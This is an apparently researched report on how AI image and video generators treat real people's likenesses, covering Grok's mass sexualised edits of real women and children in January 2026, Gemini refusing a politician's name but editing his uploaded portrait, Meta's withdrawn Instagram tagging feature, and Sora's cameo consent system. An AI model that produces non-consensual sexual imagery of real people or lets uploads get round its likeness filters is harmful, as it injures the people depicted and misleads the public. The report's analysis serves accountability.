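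### The rule in December 2026

OpenAI's current usage policies do not mention public figures or an opt-out. They forbid harassment, defamation, non-consensual intimate content, impersonation and political campaigning, whoever is in the picture. The ban on campaigning is in tension with the addendum, in which OpenAI welcomed political speech. For example, a candidate's campaign may not use ChatGPT to make a poster, although a comedian may use it to mock the candidate.

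The clause on likenesses that could "confuse authenticity" did not replace the opt-out, because both were in force in October 2025. The clause was already in a copy of the policies printed on 3 October, and on 9 October the Columbia Journalism Review reported that public figures who didn't want to appear had to fill in the opt-out form. OpenAI's notes on the latest update list changes on training other models, children and high-stakes decisions, but none on likenesses.

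The July 2025 guidance appears to be the last document in which OpenAI itself described the opt-out. The company has not announced that it withdrew the form, so the opt-out probably still stands. But the current usage policies and the last two system cards don't mention it, so a politician who has not yet opted out and reads only those documents is in much the same position as if there were no opt-out.

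The written rule for still images therefore mainly restricts harmful uses, and it puts much of the burden on users. ChatGPT is allowed to produce a realistic picture of a named senator, but a user who then passes it off as real would break OpenAI's policies. In its training material for users, OpenAI also advises them to make sure they have permission whenever they generate images of real people. It presents this as good practice, and requiring permission would forbid most satire.

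OpenAI's enforcement may be stricter in places than its written rule. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that was online by August 2026, a user called tong-118 asked the company to treat traditional fine art differently from photorealistic images in requests for public figures. Mark G., who seemed to be answering for the company, called the distinction interesting and logged the idea as a possible improvement. He did not promise a change or say that ChatGPT already allowed such paintings. This is one user's account, with no examples of the refused requests. If it is accurate, OpenAI's filters still block some pictures that its written rule permits, since few people would mistake an oil painting for evidence that something happened.

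## What happened when xAI set looser rules for Grok?

When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave Grok its first image features in August 2024, OpenAI still refused to depict public figures and Google had not yet restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people. xAI made its looser rules a selling point, and Bloomberg Law later wrote that the company presented Grok as less restrained than its rivals.

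xAI (2025) told users they were free to use Grok as they saw fit, provided they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and were "a good human", in an acceptable use policy that took effect in January 2025. The list of banned uses was short. Those involving real people were pornographic likenesses, the sexualisation of children, and violations of privacy or of the right of publicity (the legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, image or voice). xAI also told users not to mislead people about where an image came from. The policy did not mention public figures or altering a photograph of someone else.

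### From picture generator to photo editor

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under Canada's privacy law for businesses, describes how Grok's image generation expanded. At first Grok used another company's image model and made pictures only inside X, Musk's social network. In December 2024 xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, and added image generation to Grok's separate app and website. In March 2025 it let people request pictures from the Grok account in public threads on X, and about a month later the account began editing pictures on request too. In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which preserved people's faces more accurately when editing photographs.

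xAI did not have to relax any rule about real people to make these changes, but they greatly raised the stakes of the rule it had. A ChatGPT user who wanted to alter a stranger's photograph had to find it and upload it, and got the result in private. On X the photograph was already there. Anyone could reply to it with a request, and the Grok account would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the person in it and all their followers could see it.

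In the summer of 2025, xAI also added a "spicy" mode for adult content. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) dates its release to August, while Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* dates it to July, as part of the new image and video tool. Adarsh's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (2025) described it as a paid feature that made sexually explicit videos. xAI's policy still banned pornographic likenesses of real people, so the mode was officially meant for fictional adults.

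The mode removed a safeguard. A filter that blocks all nudity will stop a fake nude of a real woman even if it fails to recognize that she is real. Once a vendor allows nudity for invented people, its software has to distinguish them from real people every time, and a mistake can produce a fake nude of a real person.

### Christmas 2025 to early January 2026

On 23 and 24 December 2025, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including ones that other people had posted. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and that they then began to investigate. That day the Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

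On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that interest surged that day. The Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. In many cases users were asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. Musk's post probably set off the rush, but the new button, then a week old, may have contributed.

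Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January the Grok account was posting replies to users that read, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". News outlets quoted this much as they would quote a spokesperson, although it was text generated by a chatbot and xAI's representatives had not answered Bloomberg Law's questions. Musk first responded to the pictures by laughing at them, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

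The people in the pictures could do little but complain in the same threads. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January under a sexualised image of herself. Futurism reported on 7 January that users had also started making images of women in swastika bikinis, including one of a Jewish Holocaust survivor.

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms, concluded instead that users did not need to, because Grok made the images in response to simple, direct requests. The evidence favours AI Forensics for most of the images. Its researchers found that "bikini" and "clothing" were among the most common terms in the requests, and people who are evading a filter don't usually name what it is supposed to block. The companies' account may still be right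 about some of the most explicit pictures.

### How many images, and of whom

AI Forensics, New York Times reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had earlier tested Midjourney, each tried to count the images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives the AI Forensics count, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* details the Center's estimate. All three covered only images that the Grok account posted publicly on X.

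| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexual poses, revealing clothing (swimwear included) or sexual fluids, for anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

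The researcher Genevieve Oh looked at 24 hours of posts in early January and calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, an even higher figure, according to TechSpot.

The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things over different days. The New York Times counted only women and chose a cautious figure, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center based its main estimate on 20,000 images picked at random, so the sampling error in its 65% figure should be within about one percentage point. Its estimate for children is much rougher because it scaled up from only 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. That gave a total of about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

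Classification errors are a bigger worry. All three groups used AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which is enough to catch a very inaccurate classifier but could miss an error of several percentage points. The New York Times reviewed a selection. The Decoder's table describes the Center's analysis as AI-assisted, but a spokesperson for the Center told South West Londoner that the sample had been "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). Both could be true if people checked the software's choices. Age is especially hard for people or software to judge from a picture.

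None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualised under the Center's definition, and so would a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit. The best clue about consent comes from Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account. About 95% of them were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. The replies include some from people who were only asking Grok a question, but they still make it unlikely that most of the people in the edited photographs had asked for the edits themselves.

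In some of the worst cases Bouchaud found, teenagers posted photographs of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked Grok for sexualised or degrading versions and got them. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, mostly not in a sexualised way. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing.

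Only 6% of the images showed a public figure that Google's Gemini model could recognise. Bouchaud inferred that most of the others showed ordinary users or minor influencers. A ban on public figures like the one in DALL·E 3 would have stopped few of these pictures, and a rule against sexualised edits of any real photograph would have stopped far more, because the victims were mostly private people whose faces came from their own photographs.

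Grok also depicted politicians freely. About a third of the more than 350 public figures in the sample were political, including Donald Trump, Narendra Modi, Emmanuel Macron and Keir Starmer. Bouchaud saw no apparent safeguard against using such pictures for propaganda. These pictures got much less attention than the sexual ones, and nothing xAI announced in January restricted them.

### The retreat

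X first let only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account. The New York Times dates this change to 8 January and AI Forensics to 9 January. Subscribers' share of the images then rose from 22% to virtually all, and the total number of images fell sharply.

AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the ability. A paywall gives some protection against abuse because it raises the cost and makes users easier to trace. But it changes only who can ask for an edit, and the tool still has to decide which edits to allow (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The new rule did not protect women whose photographs were altered by subscribers.

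On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. X also introduced geoblocking, which disables such images only for users in places where they are illegal. The announcement came 17 days after the companies say they learned of the problem.

The same day, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films. He called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary elsewhere with local law. So xAI stayed permissive on sexual content and tightened only its rules on real people.

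The measures had some effect. AI Forensics found that fewer than 10% of the Grok account's images from 13 and 14 January showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. Part of that sample predates the announcement, so X had probably begun blocking requests before then. The paywall may also have driven away the people most interested in making such pictures.

However, Conger and colleagues and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that users could still make sexualised images of real people in other ways after 14 January. AI Forensics found the same on 20 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate said that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

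Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official on Grok's website in June. Some may have been old images that the site was still hosting, rather than new ones. That month, the Canadian regulator acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but found that they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

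### The rule in December 2026

SpaceX bought xAI's parent company in February 2026, and the business now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Its written rule on real people is much more specific than the one xAI had in January 2025. The policy in force since August bans undressing real people or "otherwise altering a real person's image or likeness" to show them in a sexual context (SpaceXSI, 2026). ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) shows that this clause was already in place on 12 July. The company may well have added it in response to the events of January 2026, but the record doesn't show when it did so.

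The clause makes no exception for consent. Read literally, it stops users from making sexualised pictures even of themselves, which is stricter than OpenAI's general rule on likenesses. X's safety team was less clear in November 2026, when it objected to explicit images of real people made "without their consent" but also said that Grok's protections were designed to refuse any request for such images.

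SpaceXSI still has a harm-based rule for pictures that aren't sexual, but the rule now lists more harms. Besides deceptive impersonation, it prohibits depicting a person in a defamatory way or "in a false light", a phrase from American privacy law for misleading portrayals. A realistic picture of a senator at a protest she never attended could break the rule on that ground too. The policy has no general ban on depicting public figures and no opt-out.

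Grok's current behavior is harder to establish. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November, and Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before filing, according to Popular AI. Virginia is the company's opponent in court, but the company has not published refusal rates to check the claim against.

SpaceXSI also puts much of the responsibility on users. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, has users guarantee that they have every permission needed for any likeness they supply. X's own terms govern Grok inside X instead. The companies also told the Canadian regulator that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that users generate it for personal and artistic purposes. The companies admitted that they had no process for getting consent from the people depicted.

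Stability AI had also left responsibility to the user in 2022, but it never saw what people asked for. Every request to Grok went through xAI's systems, and on X the company's account posted the result. The Canadian regulator rejected the companies' argument on similar grounds, because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. xAI has since sued one user over sexualised images he made with Grok.

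### Did looser rules win users?

The looser rules drew attention, as the jump in images showed. About 8,500 different people had requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample, so the images didn't come from a small group of heavy users. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention Grok's images, and major news can also push up traffic on X. Musk praised the growth in users that week.

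Virginia and Oregon go further and allege that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. Virginia's complaint includes the phrase "a market opportunity for more profits". Internal documents proving this would be unusually direct evidence that a vendor chose loose rules for commercial reasons. The allegation is so far unproven, and the company denies that it tolerated such images.

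It is much less clear whether the new users stayed. The companies told the Canadian regulator that X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in April 2025 and xAI had 1.3 million in February 2026, but figures for different services at different times can't be used to measure growth. It's also hard to separate the effect of the loose rule from that of the product. A free, one-click photo editor inside a social network might have attracted many users even if it had blocked requests to undress people.

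The drawbacks are easier to see. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, so it temporarily lost users there, and several other governments opened investigations. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated in its stock market listing documents that it might have to pay more than €460 million because of legal risks connected with Grok. The estimate covers only those legal risks.

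## What did Google, Meta and the other image vendors do?

Grok could easily alter strangers' photographs because X already held them. Google and Meta also store their users' photographs, and in 2026 both connected their image generators to these collections. Google's generator used the customer's own photo library, while Meta's used other people's public Instagram accounts. Meta withdrew its feature after three days. Google kept its feature, and by then its generator had also begun to depict politicians by name.

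### Google refuses a name but accepts a portrait

When Google let Gemini draw people again in August 2024, it restricted images of identifiable individuals, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Relaunches AI Image Creation With New Safeguards*. In August 2025 it added a much better photo editor, which became known as Nano Banana. The editor's main attraction was keeping a person recognisable from one picture to the next. Large numbers of users uploaded photographs to turn themselves into miniature figures, according to heise's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*.

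In *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* (Digital Camera World), photography journalist Hillary Grigonis tested how the old restriction worked with the new editor. When she used a text prompt to ask for a photograph of Donald Trump, Gemini refused, with a reply that pictures of real people, including public figures, could be misused. But when she uploaded Trump's official portrait and asked for a new version, Gemini quickly produced a recognisable picture of him.

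This was roughly the reverse of OpenAI's rule at the time, which let users name a politician but required consent to edit a photograph of one. Google probably didn't intend the difference. A filter can catch a name in a prompt fairly easily, but to block an uploaded portrait, the software has to recognise the face. Google could have refused all uploaded faces, as OpenAI did for three months in 2022, but that would have removed the feature people liked most.

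Grigonis told Google what she had found. The next day Gemini refused the same request, though after repeated attempts she still got a picture that could pass for a politician. She couldn't tell whether Google had begun to fix the problem or she had been lucky the day before. Her few requests show that the ban on names protected politicians poorly once users could supply a photograph, but not how often the editor allowed images of politicians.

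Gemini's explanation of its refusal is weak evidence of Google's policy. The chatbot wrote that it could not create images of recognisable people, yet Grigonis had just used it to make recognisable pictures of herself.

### Nano Banana Pro depicts politicians by name

Google released a more realistic generator, Nano Banana Pro, on 20 November 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested it for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*. Nine of their prompts involved public figures, and the generator depicted them every time, including Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. One picture showed Kennedy at a government podium announcing an invented link between autism and Tylenol used during circumcisions.

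The testers identified people by name and supplied no photographs. Gemini had refused such requests from Grigonis a few months earlier. NewsGuard found no public Google policy against depicting living public figures. Users could now make more pictures of politicians, but it is unclear whether Google had decided to relax its rule or had released a new model with different filters, because the company asked to see the images and then gave no comment.

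The generator also added real people whom the testers hadn't named. When they asked for an MSNBC broadcast, it included one of the network's presenters, Nicolle Wallace. When they asked for a false social media post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it supplied her name, Julie Masino. Cracker Barrel told NewsGuard that she had never written the post or given permission for her name or likeness to be used with it. A filter that looks for names in prompts would have missed both women. To catch such cases, Google would have to check the finished picture with software that recognises news presenters and chief executives as well as presidents.

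Google marked the pictures with a visible watermark and an invisible SynthID one. But the photography site PetaPixel noted in *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) that there were few safeguards against recreating someone's likeness, and doubted that people scrolling through social media would stop to ask Gemini whether a picture was AI-generated.

### Google's written rules

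Google's rules on real people are now based on harm. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid: threats to child safety, dangerous activities, gratuitous violence, harmful factual errors, harassment and sexually explicit material. The list does not mention public figures, likeness or consent.

Some of these categories still protect real people. Google bars "malicious attacks" on individuals. It also bars explicit sexual material whoever is in it, so Gemini's filters, unlike Grok's, don't have to distinguish real people from invented ones. Google limits its category of factual errors to those involving serious harm to health, safety or finances, and its examples include false medical information and inaccurate news about ongoing violence. The picture of Kennedy might qualify as false medical information. A realistic picture of a senator at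 a peaceful protest she never attended probably wouldn't fall into the category.

Google's Prohibited Use Policy, which binds users, covers more of these cases. NewsGuard quotes its ban on "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities", and Google Cloud lists non-consensual intimate images among the things it forbids. Search Engine Journal reported that Google may make exceptions for educational, artistic or journalistic uses, among others, and for cases "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". These exceptions leave room for satire, but users can't know in advance how Google will judge a particular picture.

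Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* includes a warning that applies to editing photographs of other people: "Be sure not to violate others' copyright or privacy rights." The same page promotes blending several photographs into one scene and making memes, but it does not tell users to ask permission from the people in the photographs.

Google mentions consent on a complaints page, where people can report that another user has generated or altered their likeness without their "explicit consent", which "may violate" the Prohibited Use Policy. So Google treats consent as relevant after someone objects, but doesn't clearly require it beforehand.

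To complain to Google, the person shown in a picture must be at least 18, have a personal Google account, and live where Google offers selfie verification. They must upload the picture, give their full legal name and pass an identity check. The complaint can't go forward if Google's software finds that a Google tool didn't make the picture. Google does not report back on the investigation. If it upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the account of whoever made the picture. Asking Google to remove the picture requires a separate report.

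Some of these requirements make sense, since without them anyone could file complaints against satirists in a politician's name. But they exclude children, and the selfie check seems to prevent parents from complaining for them. OpenAI's opt-out is meant to stop future pictures, whereas a person who complains to Google has to find a picture first, and nothing on the page suggests that a successful complaint stops other users from making more.

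Google's developer documentation fits these rules, since the setting in *Enum ProminentPeople.Known* allows prominent people by default. Google's wording for its older Imagen models changed in the same direction. The adults-only setting in the Google Cloud documentation covers celebrities, whereas an earlier copy of the page did not mention them.

However, Google may have tightened the rule it enforces since it released Nano Banana 2 in February 2026. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, tells customers that Google now rejects requests to generate or edit pictures of celebrities and politicians. *Critical Usability Failure*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains that Gemini refused to draw the shadow of a king having his crown knocked off, and that the refusal cited rules on public figures.

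Both sources are weak. APIYI is a reseller, not Google, and the complaint concerns one undated request. But a reseller has a practical reason to know which requests fail, because its customers ask. Google Cloud's filter codes for celebrities could be consistent with the permissive default if they apply only when a developer has blocked prominent people or when the scene is harmful. The safest conclusion is that Google's written rules permit pictures of public figures, but what its products allow may vary by model and between Google's app and other companies' apps.

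### Google Photos and the people in it

In April 2026 Google let Gemini use photos from a user's library to generate images of the people in them. The feature is part of Personal Intelligence, an optional service that connects Gemini to a person's Gmail, calendar, photos and other Google data. Previously, users who wanted a picture of their family had to describe everyone or upload photos. Now Gemini can use the names they have attached to faces in Google Photos to choose reference pictures automatically, then put those people in a new scene. Users can see which photos it chose and pick others.

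Google started with paying subscribers in the United States. According to heise, it did not offer Personal Intelligence in Europe and emphasised that it would not use private photographs directly to train its models. By then it had extended Personal Intelligence to other countries, including India and Japan (Quartz, 2026).

Only the owner of the library has to opt in. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* calls this a "consent gap", because the friends, relatives and children in the photographs never agreed. If someone labelled a niece's face years ago to find pictures of her birthday, the image generator now also uses that label as a guide to what she looks like.

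The uncle could already have uploaded a photograph of his niece, but he would have had to choose it and think, however briefly, about who was in it. Gemini now chooses the photograph for him. He sees the result in private, unlike the pictures that Grok posted in public threads, and most people who use the feature presumably want a silly family portrait.

Google's age limit doesn't protect the people in the photographs either, because it applies only to users, and a child can't use the complaint form.

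### Meta lets users tag strangers

Meta launched Muse Image, the first image generator from its Superintelligence Labs division, on 7 July 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had previously relied on outside vendors, including Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Most of the uses Meta advertised were ordinary, such as restoring old photographs, trying on hairstyles and removing a stranger from the background.

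One new feature let users of the Meta AI app type an Instagram account's handle to have the generator use photographs from that account as a reference. In the original announcement, which Marketing Edge reposted, Meta described this as bringing "specific Instagram profiles right into your images", for example to design an event invitation.

Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reported that the feature covered any adult's public account unless the person opted out. Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness.

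The user typed a name and Meta supplied the photograph, so the feature combined generating images by name with editing uploaded photos. This made ordinary people with public accounts as easy to depict as celebrities.

Opting out took effort. Barmann (2026) explained in *Meta Once Again Steps In It* that people had to switch off the "reuse" of their posts or make their accounts private, which is impractical for anyone who earns a living from a public account. The change reportedly applied only to new posts, so people had to adjust older ones individually. Instagram's help page grouped AI images with older features such as remixes and stickers, so a creator who welcomed remixes but not AI pictures may have had to refuse both.

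The limit to adult accounts also had a weakness, because it depended on who owned the account. Many adults post pictures of their children and friends, who had no setting to change because the photographs weren't theirs.

### Three days of objections

Meta defended the feature by telling Axios that the generator had built-in protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people". This defence doesn't address people's objections to a stranger using their face even in a harmless picture.

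Most of the critics made that second objection. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Axios that Meta had "once again chosen the creepiest possible path". The talent agency CAA contacted Meta on behalf of its clients and called for an opt-in rule. It wanted artists to be able to set terms, monitor how people used their likenesses and prevent unauthorised endorsements. SAG-AFTRA, the largest American actors' union, told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* reported that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people to switch the feature off. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) reported that Allegra Spender, an Australian member of parliament, opted out at once.

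CAA and SAG-AFTRA have a commercial interest in an opt-in rule, since their clients and members sell the use of their faces and could then charge for something that Muse Image gave away. But the consent argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it is stronger for people who aren't famous, because an actor has an agent who can call Meta, while a hairdresser might never have learned that the feature existed.

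On Thursday 9 July, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and thinking about its next steps. Meta switched the feature off on Friday afternoon. In a note added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant "to give people control over whether their public content could be referenced", but conceded that the feature had "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA called the decision "the right thing to do", according to AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026).

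Meta acted much faster than xAI had with Grok, and the press coverage of those three days dealt mainly with people's fears rather than documented abuse. The decision was probably easier for Meta because it could remove one way of supplying a photograph and keep the generator, whereas loose rules were part of how X sold Grok. Meta also needs celebrities to post on Instagram, and some of the most influential objectors represented them. Meta cited only feedback as its reason, so these explanations are guesses.

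The tagging feature used photographs as references for a particular picture, which is different from training an AI model on them, so withdrawing it settled nothing about training. Critics sometimes described the feature as training on people's posts, and *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, puts the objection that way. CMS also pointed out that the withdrawal left open what would happen to pictures users had already made.

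Meta also did not stop people from using photographs of others. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes combining many reference images, including images of people. The generator can also search the web for reference images, though Meta does not say whether it looks up faces. A user can still save a stranger's Instagram photograph and upload it, as with most rival tools. Meta restored this small obstacle, which its feature had removed, and its written rule for uploads remained a list of harms.

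### Why vendors that sell to businesses may want strict rules

Adobe has one of the strictest rules of any large company in this market, at least for pictures it helps others sell. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars people who submit AI-generated pictures to its stock library from using the name of a real, known person in the prompt, title or keywords. Adobe would therefore reject a picture made with an actor's name in the prompt, even if it looked nothing like the actor.

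Adobe's stock library makes an exception for "illustrative editorial" content, which accompanies news or commentary, but not for AI pictures. An illustrator can therefore submit a drawing that refers to a real politician for editorial use, but not a similar AI-generated picture. These rules apply to the library's contributors and don't determine what Adobe's own generator, Firefly, will draw.

Stock-image suppliers have a clear commercial reason to exclude real people. A buyer may put a picture in an advertisement, and if the face belongs to a real person, the buyer can expect a complaint and perhaps a claim under the right of publicity. Buyers can't easily check every face, so they benefit when the supplier has already excluded real people. The supplier also loses little by doing so. For example, a furniture shop that needs a picture of a family on a sofa can use an invented family.

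A consumer making a birthday joke about a footballer will rarely worry about being sued, but will notice a refusal immediately and may try another app. The same strict rule can therefore help sell a product to companies but annoy consumers.

CMS argues more broadly that trust is becoming a competitive advantage and not just a compliance matter. CMS is a law firm that advises companies on compliance, so it has an interest in this claim. Google's developer default also complicates the argument, because businesses can block prominent people but the block is off unless they choose it. Some have good reasons not to, such as a news publisher that needs caricatures or a film studio that has licensed an actor's face, and a setting may be more useful to them than a ban.

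Business customers aren't always the reason for strict rules. Midjourney, which sells mainly by subscription, blocked every request for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump that NewsGuard tried in August 2024, before the US election. A vendor can enforce a temporary blanket ban even if its written rule, like Midjourney's, is based on harm.

### The written rules in December 2026

| Vendor | Generation by name | Upload editing | Latest dated change |
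|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Adult public figures allowed unless they opt out; listed harms banned | Consent required under the July 2025 guidance; the current policy requires it where a likeness could pass for real | By October 2025: usage policies required consent where a likeness could pass for real |
| Google (Gemini) | No ban on public figures; listed harms banned; developers can block prominent people | Allowed for adult users, who must respect others' privacy rights | April 2026: Google Photos can supply faces |
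| Meta (Muse Image) | Violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people banned | Photographs of people allowed, with the same harms banned | 10 July 2026: tagging of Instagram accounts withdrawn |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | No ban on public figures; sexual, defamatory and deceptive depictions banned | No sexualised edits of real people; users guarantee that they have permission | August 2026: current acceptable use policy took effect |
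| Midjourney | Offensive or inflammatory pictures of public figures banned | Pictures that could be used to harass or defame anyone banned | August 2024: Biden and Trump found blocked in practice |
| Adobe (stock library only) | No AI pictures made with a real, known person's name | No AI pictures that refer to real, known people | June 2026: policy page updated |

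## How have video generators handled likeness and consent?

From March 2025, ChatGPT users could ask for a picture of a living senator by name unless she had opted out. When OpenAI launched the Sora 2 video model and app six months later, it instead required living people to agree before anyone could depict them. This rule gave people far more control than the one for still images, but Sora almost immediately began producing videos that broke it.

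### Why video began with stricter rules

OpenAI released the first version of Sora in December 2024, for adults only. The *Sora System Card* (2024) said that people could misuse the option to start a video from a photograph or clip of a real person. OpenAI therefore gave this option to only some users, in what it called a likeness pilot, and did not allow uploads showing minors. As in DALL·E 3, a language model rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures.

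Before OpenAI released Sora, more than 300 early users made over 500,000 requests. Some artists wanted more freedom and told OpenAI that uploading people was a powerful creative tool. But outside testers who tried to break the safeguards showed that harmless uploads could be turned into erotic, violent or deceptive videos. OpenAI had expected Sora to need looser rules than ChatGPT in some sensitive areas because filmmakers would use it. For depictions of real people, however, ChatGPT's rules became the looser ones three months after the release, when it began drawing politicians and Sora's rule stayed strict.

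OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it had set stricter policies for Sora than for image generation because Sora was more realistic and added motion and audio. This difference matters because a fake video can show a senator announcing something in what sounds like her own voice, whereas a fake photograph of her at a podium needs a caption to explain the supposed announcement.

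Video is also harder to check. The first Sora could make clips of up to 20 seconds, and OpenAI's filters examined only one or two frames per second, depending on the kind of harm. For Sora 2, OpenAI also scanned transcripts of the audio. Transcripts don't show whose voice is speaking, and the Sora 2 system card describes no check that recognises voices. But generating a video takes long enough for a vendor to run extra checks without annoying users, as OpenAI noted in 2024. The potential harm therefore explains the stricter rule better than the difficulty of moderation does.

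### How people gave consent in Sora 2

Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025 with an invite-only social app for making and sharing short videos and remixing other users' clips. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would not generate public figures from text and would block videos of any real person who had not consented. It also banned all video uploads.

People consented through the "characters" feature, which OpenAI launched under the name "cameos". The older name is clearer, because Sora also generated cartoon characters.

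The recording people made in the app also verified their identity, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). A reviewer for the technology newsletter Platformer had to recite a series of numbers and move his head as instructed, presumably to stop people from using an old clip of someone else.

Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists four permission settings for cameos of pets and invented personas: only the owner, people the owner approved, mutual followers, or everyone. The settings for cameos of real people also ranged from private use to use by anyone.

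People could also set preferences for their cameo, such as having it always wear a fedora. In October 2025 OpenAI added controls that let people keep their cameo out of political videos or ban certain words. The Decoder described these controls as a response to criticism of abusive deepfakes. OpenAI later offered a stricter setting that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance.

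Anyone with permission to use a person's cameo could put it into a scene by describing the scene in a prompt. The person depicted did not have to approve the video first, and could only delete it or withdraw permission afterwards.

People chose who could use their likeness and, to some extent, what for, but they did not approve each video. This worked well for someone like Jake Paul, an influencer and boxer who allowed users to depict him. Their videos showed police confronting him over a fake hit-and-run and him causing a scene on an aeroplane, and he reportedly posted one of them himself.

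It worked less well for Katie Notopoulos, a journalist who opened her cameo to everyone. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, quotes her account of finding a video in which a stranger had made her look pregnant. The stranger's profile consisted entirely of such videos, which she recognised as fetish content. Willison doubted that any classifier could protect people from the enormous variety of fetishes. The videos need not contain nudity, and the same scene could be a harmless joke between friends. The word controls don't solve this, because people would have to guess in advance what strangers might find arousing.

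OpenAI's tests suggest that its filters were stricter when a video used someone's likeness. They blocked 98.4% of forbidden sexual videos with a likeness and 96.0% of those without one, so the share they missed was less than half as large. They allowed 97.6% of acceptable videos with a likeness. But the system card has no figure for how often Sora depicted someone who had not consented, which is the most basic test of an opt-in rule.

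The app built on Sora 2 had an opt-in rule, but developers who used the model in their own products had a simpler and stricter one. FLORA, which added Sora 2 to its creative software, told customers in *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) that they could not generate real people and that the model rejected uploaded images with human faces. The update mentioned no exception for people who consented, so the rule was in effect a blanket ban.

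### The dead could not opt in

Only a living person can record a cameo. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on public figures also covered dead celebrities, since the system card made no exception for them, but users generated videos of them freely. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* describes videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech, Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers welcoming the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged fans to stop sending her videos of her father.

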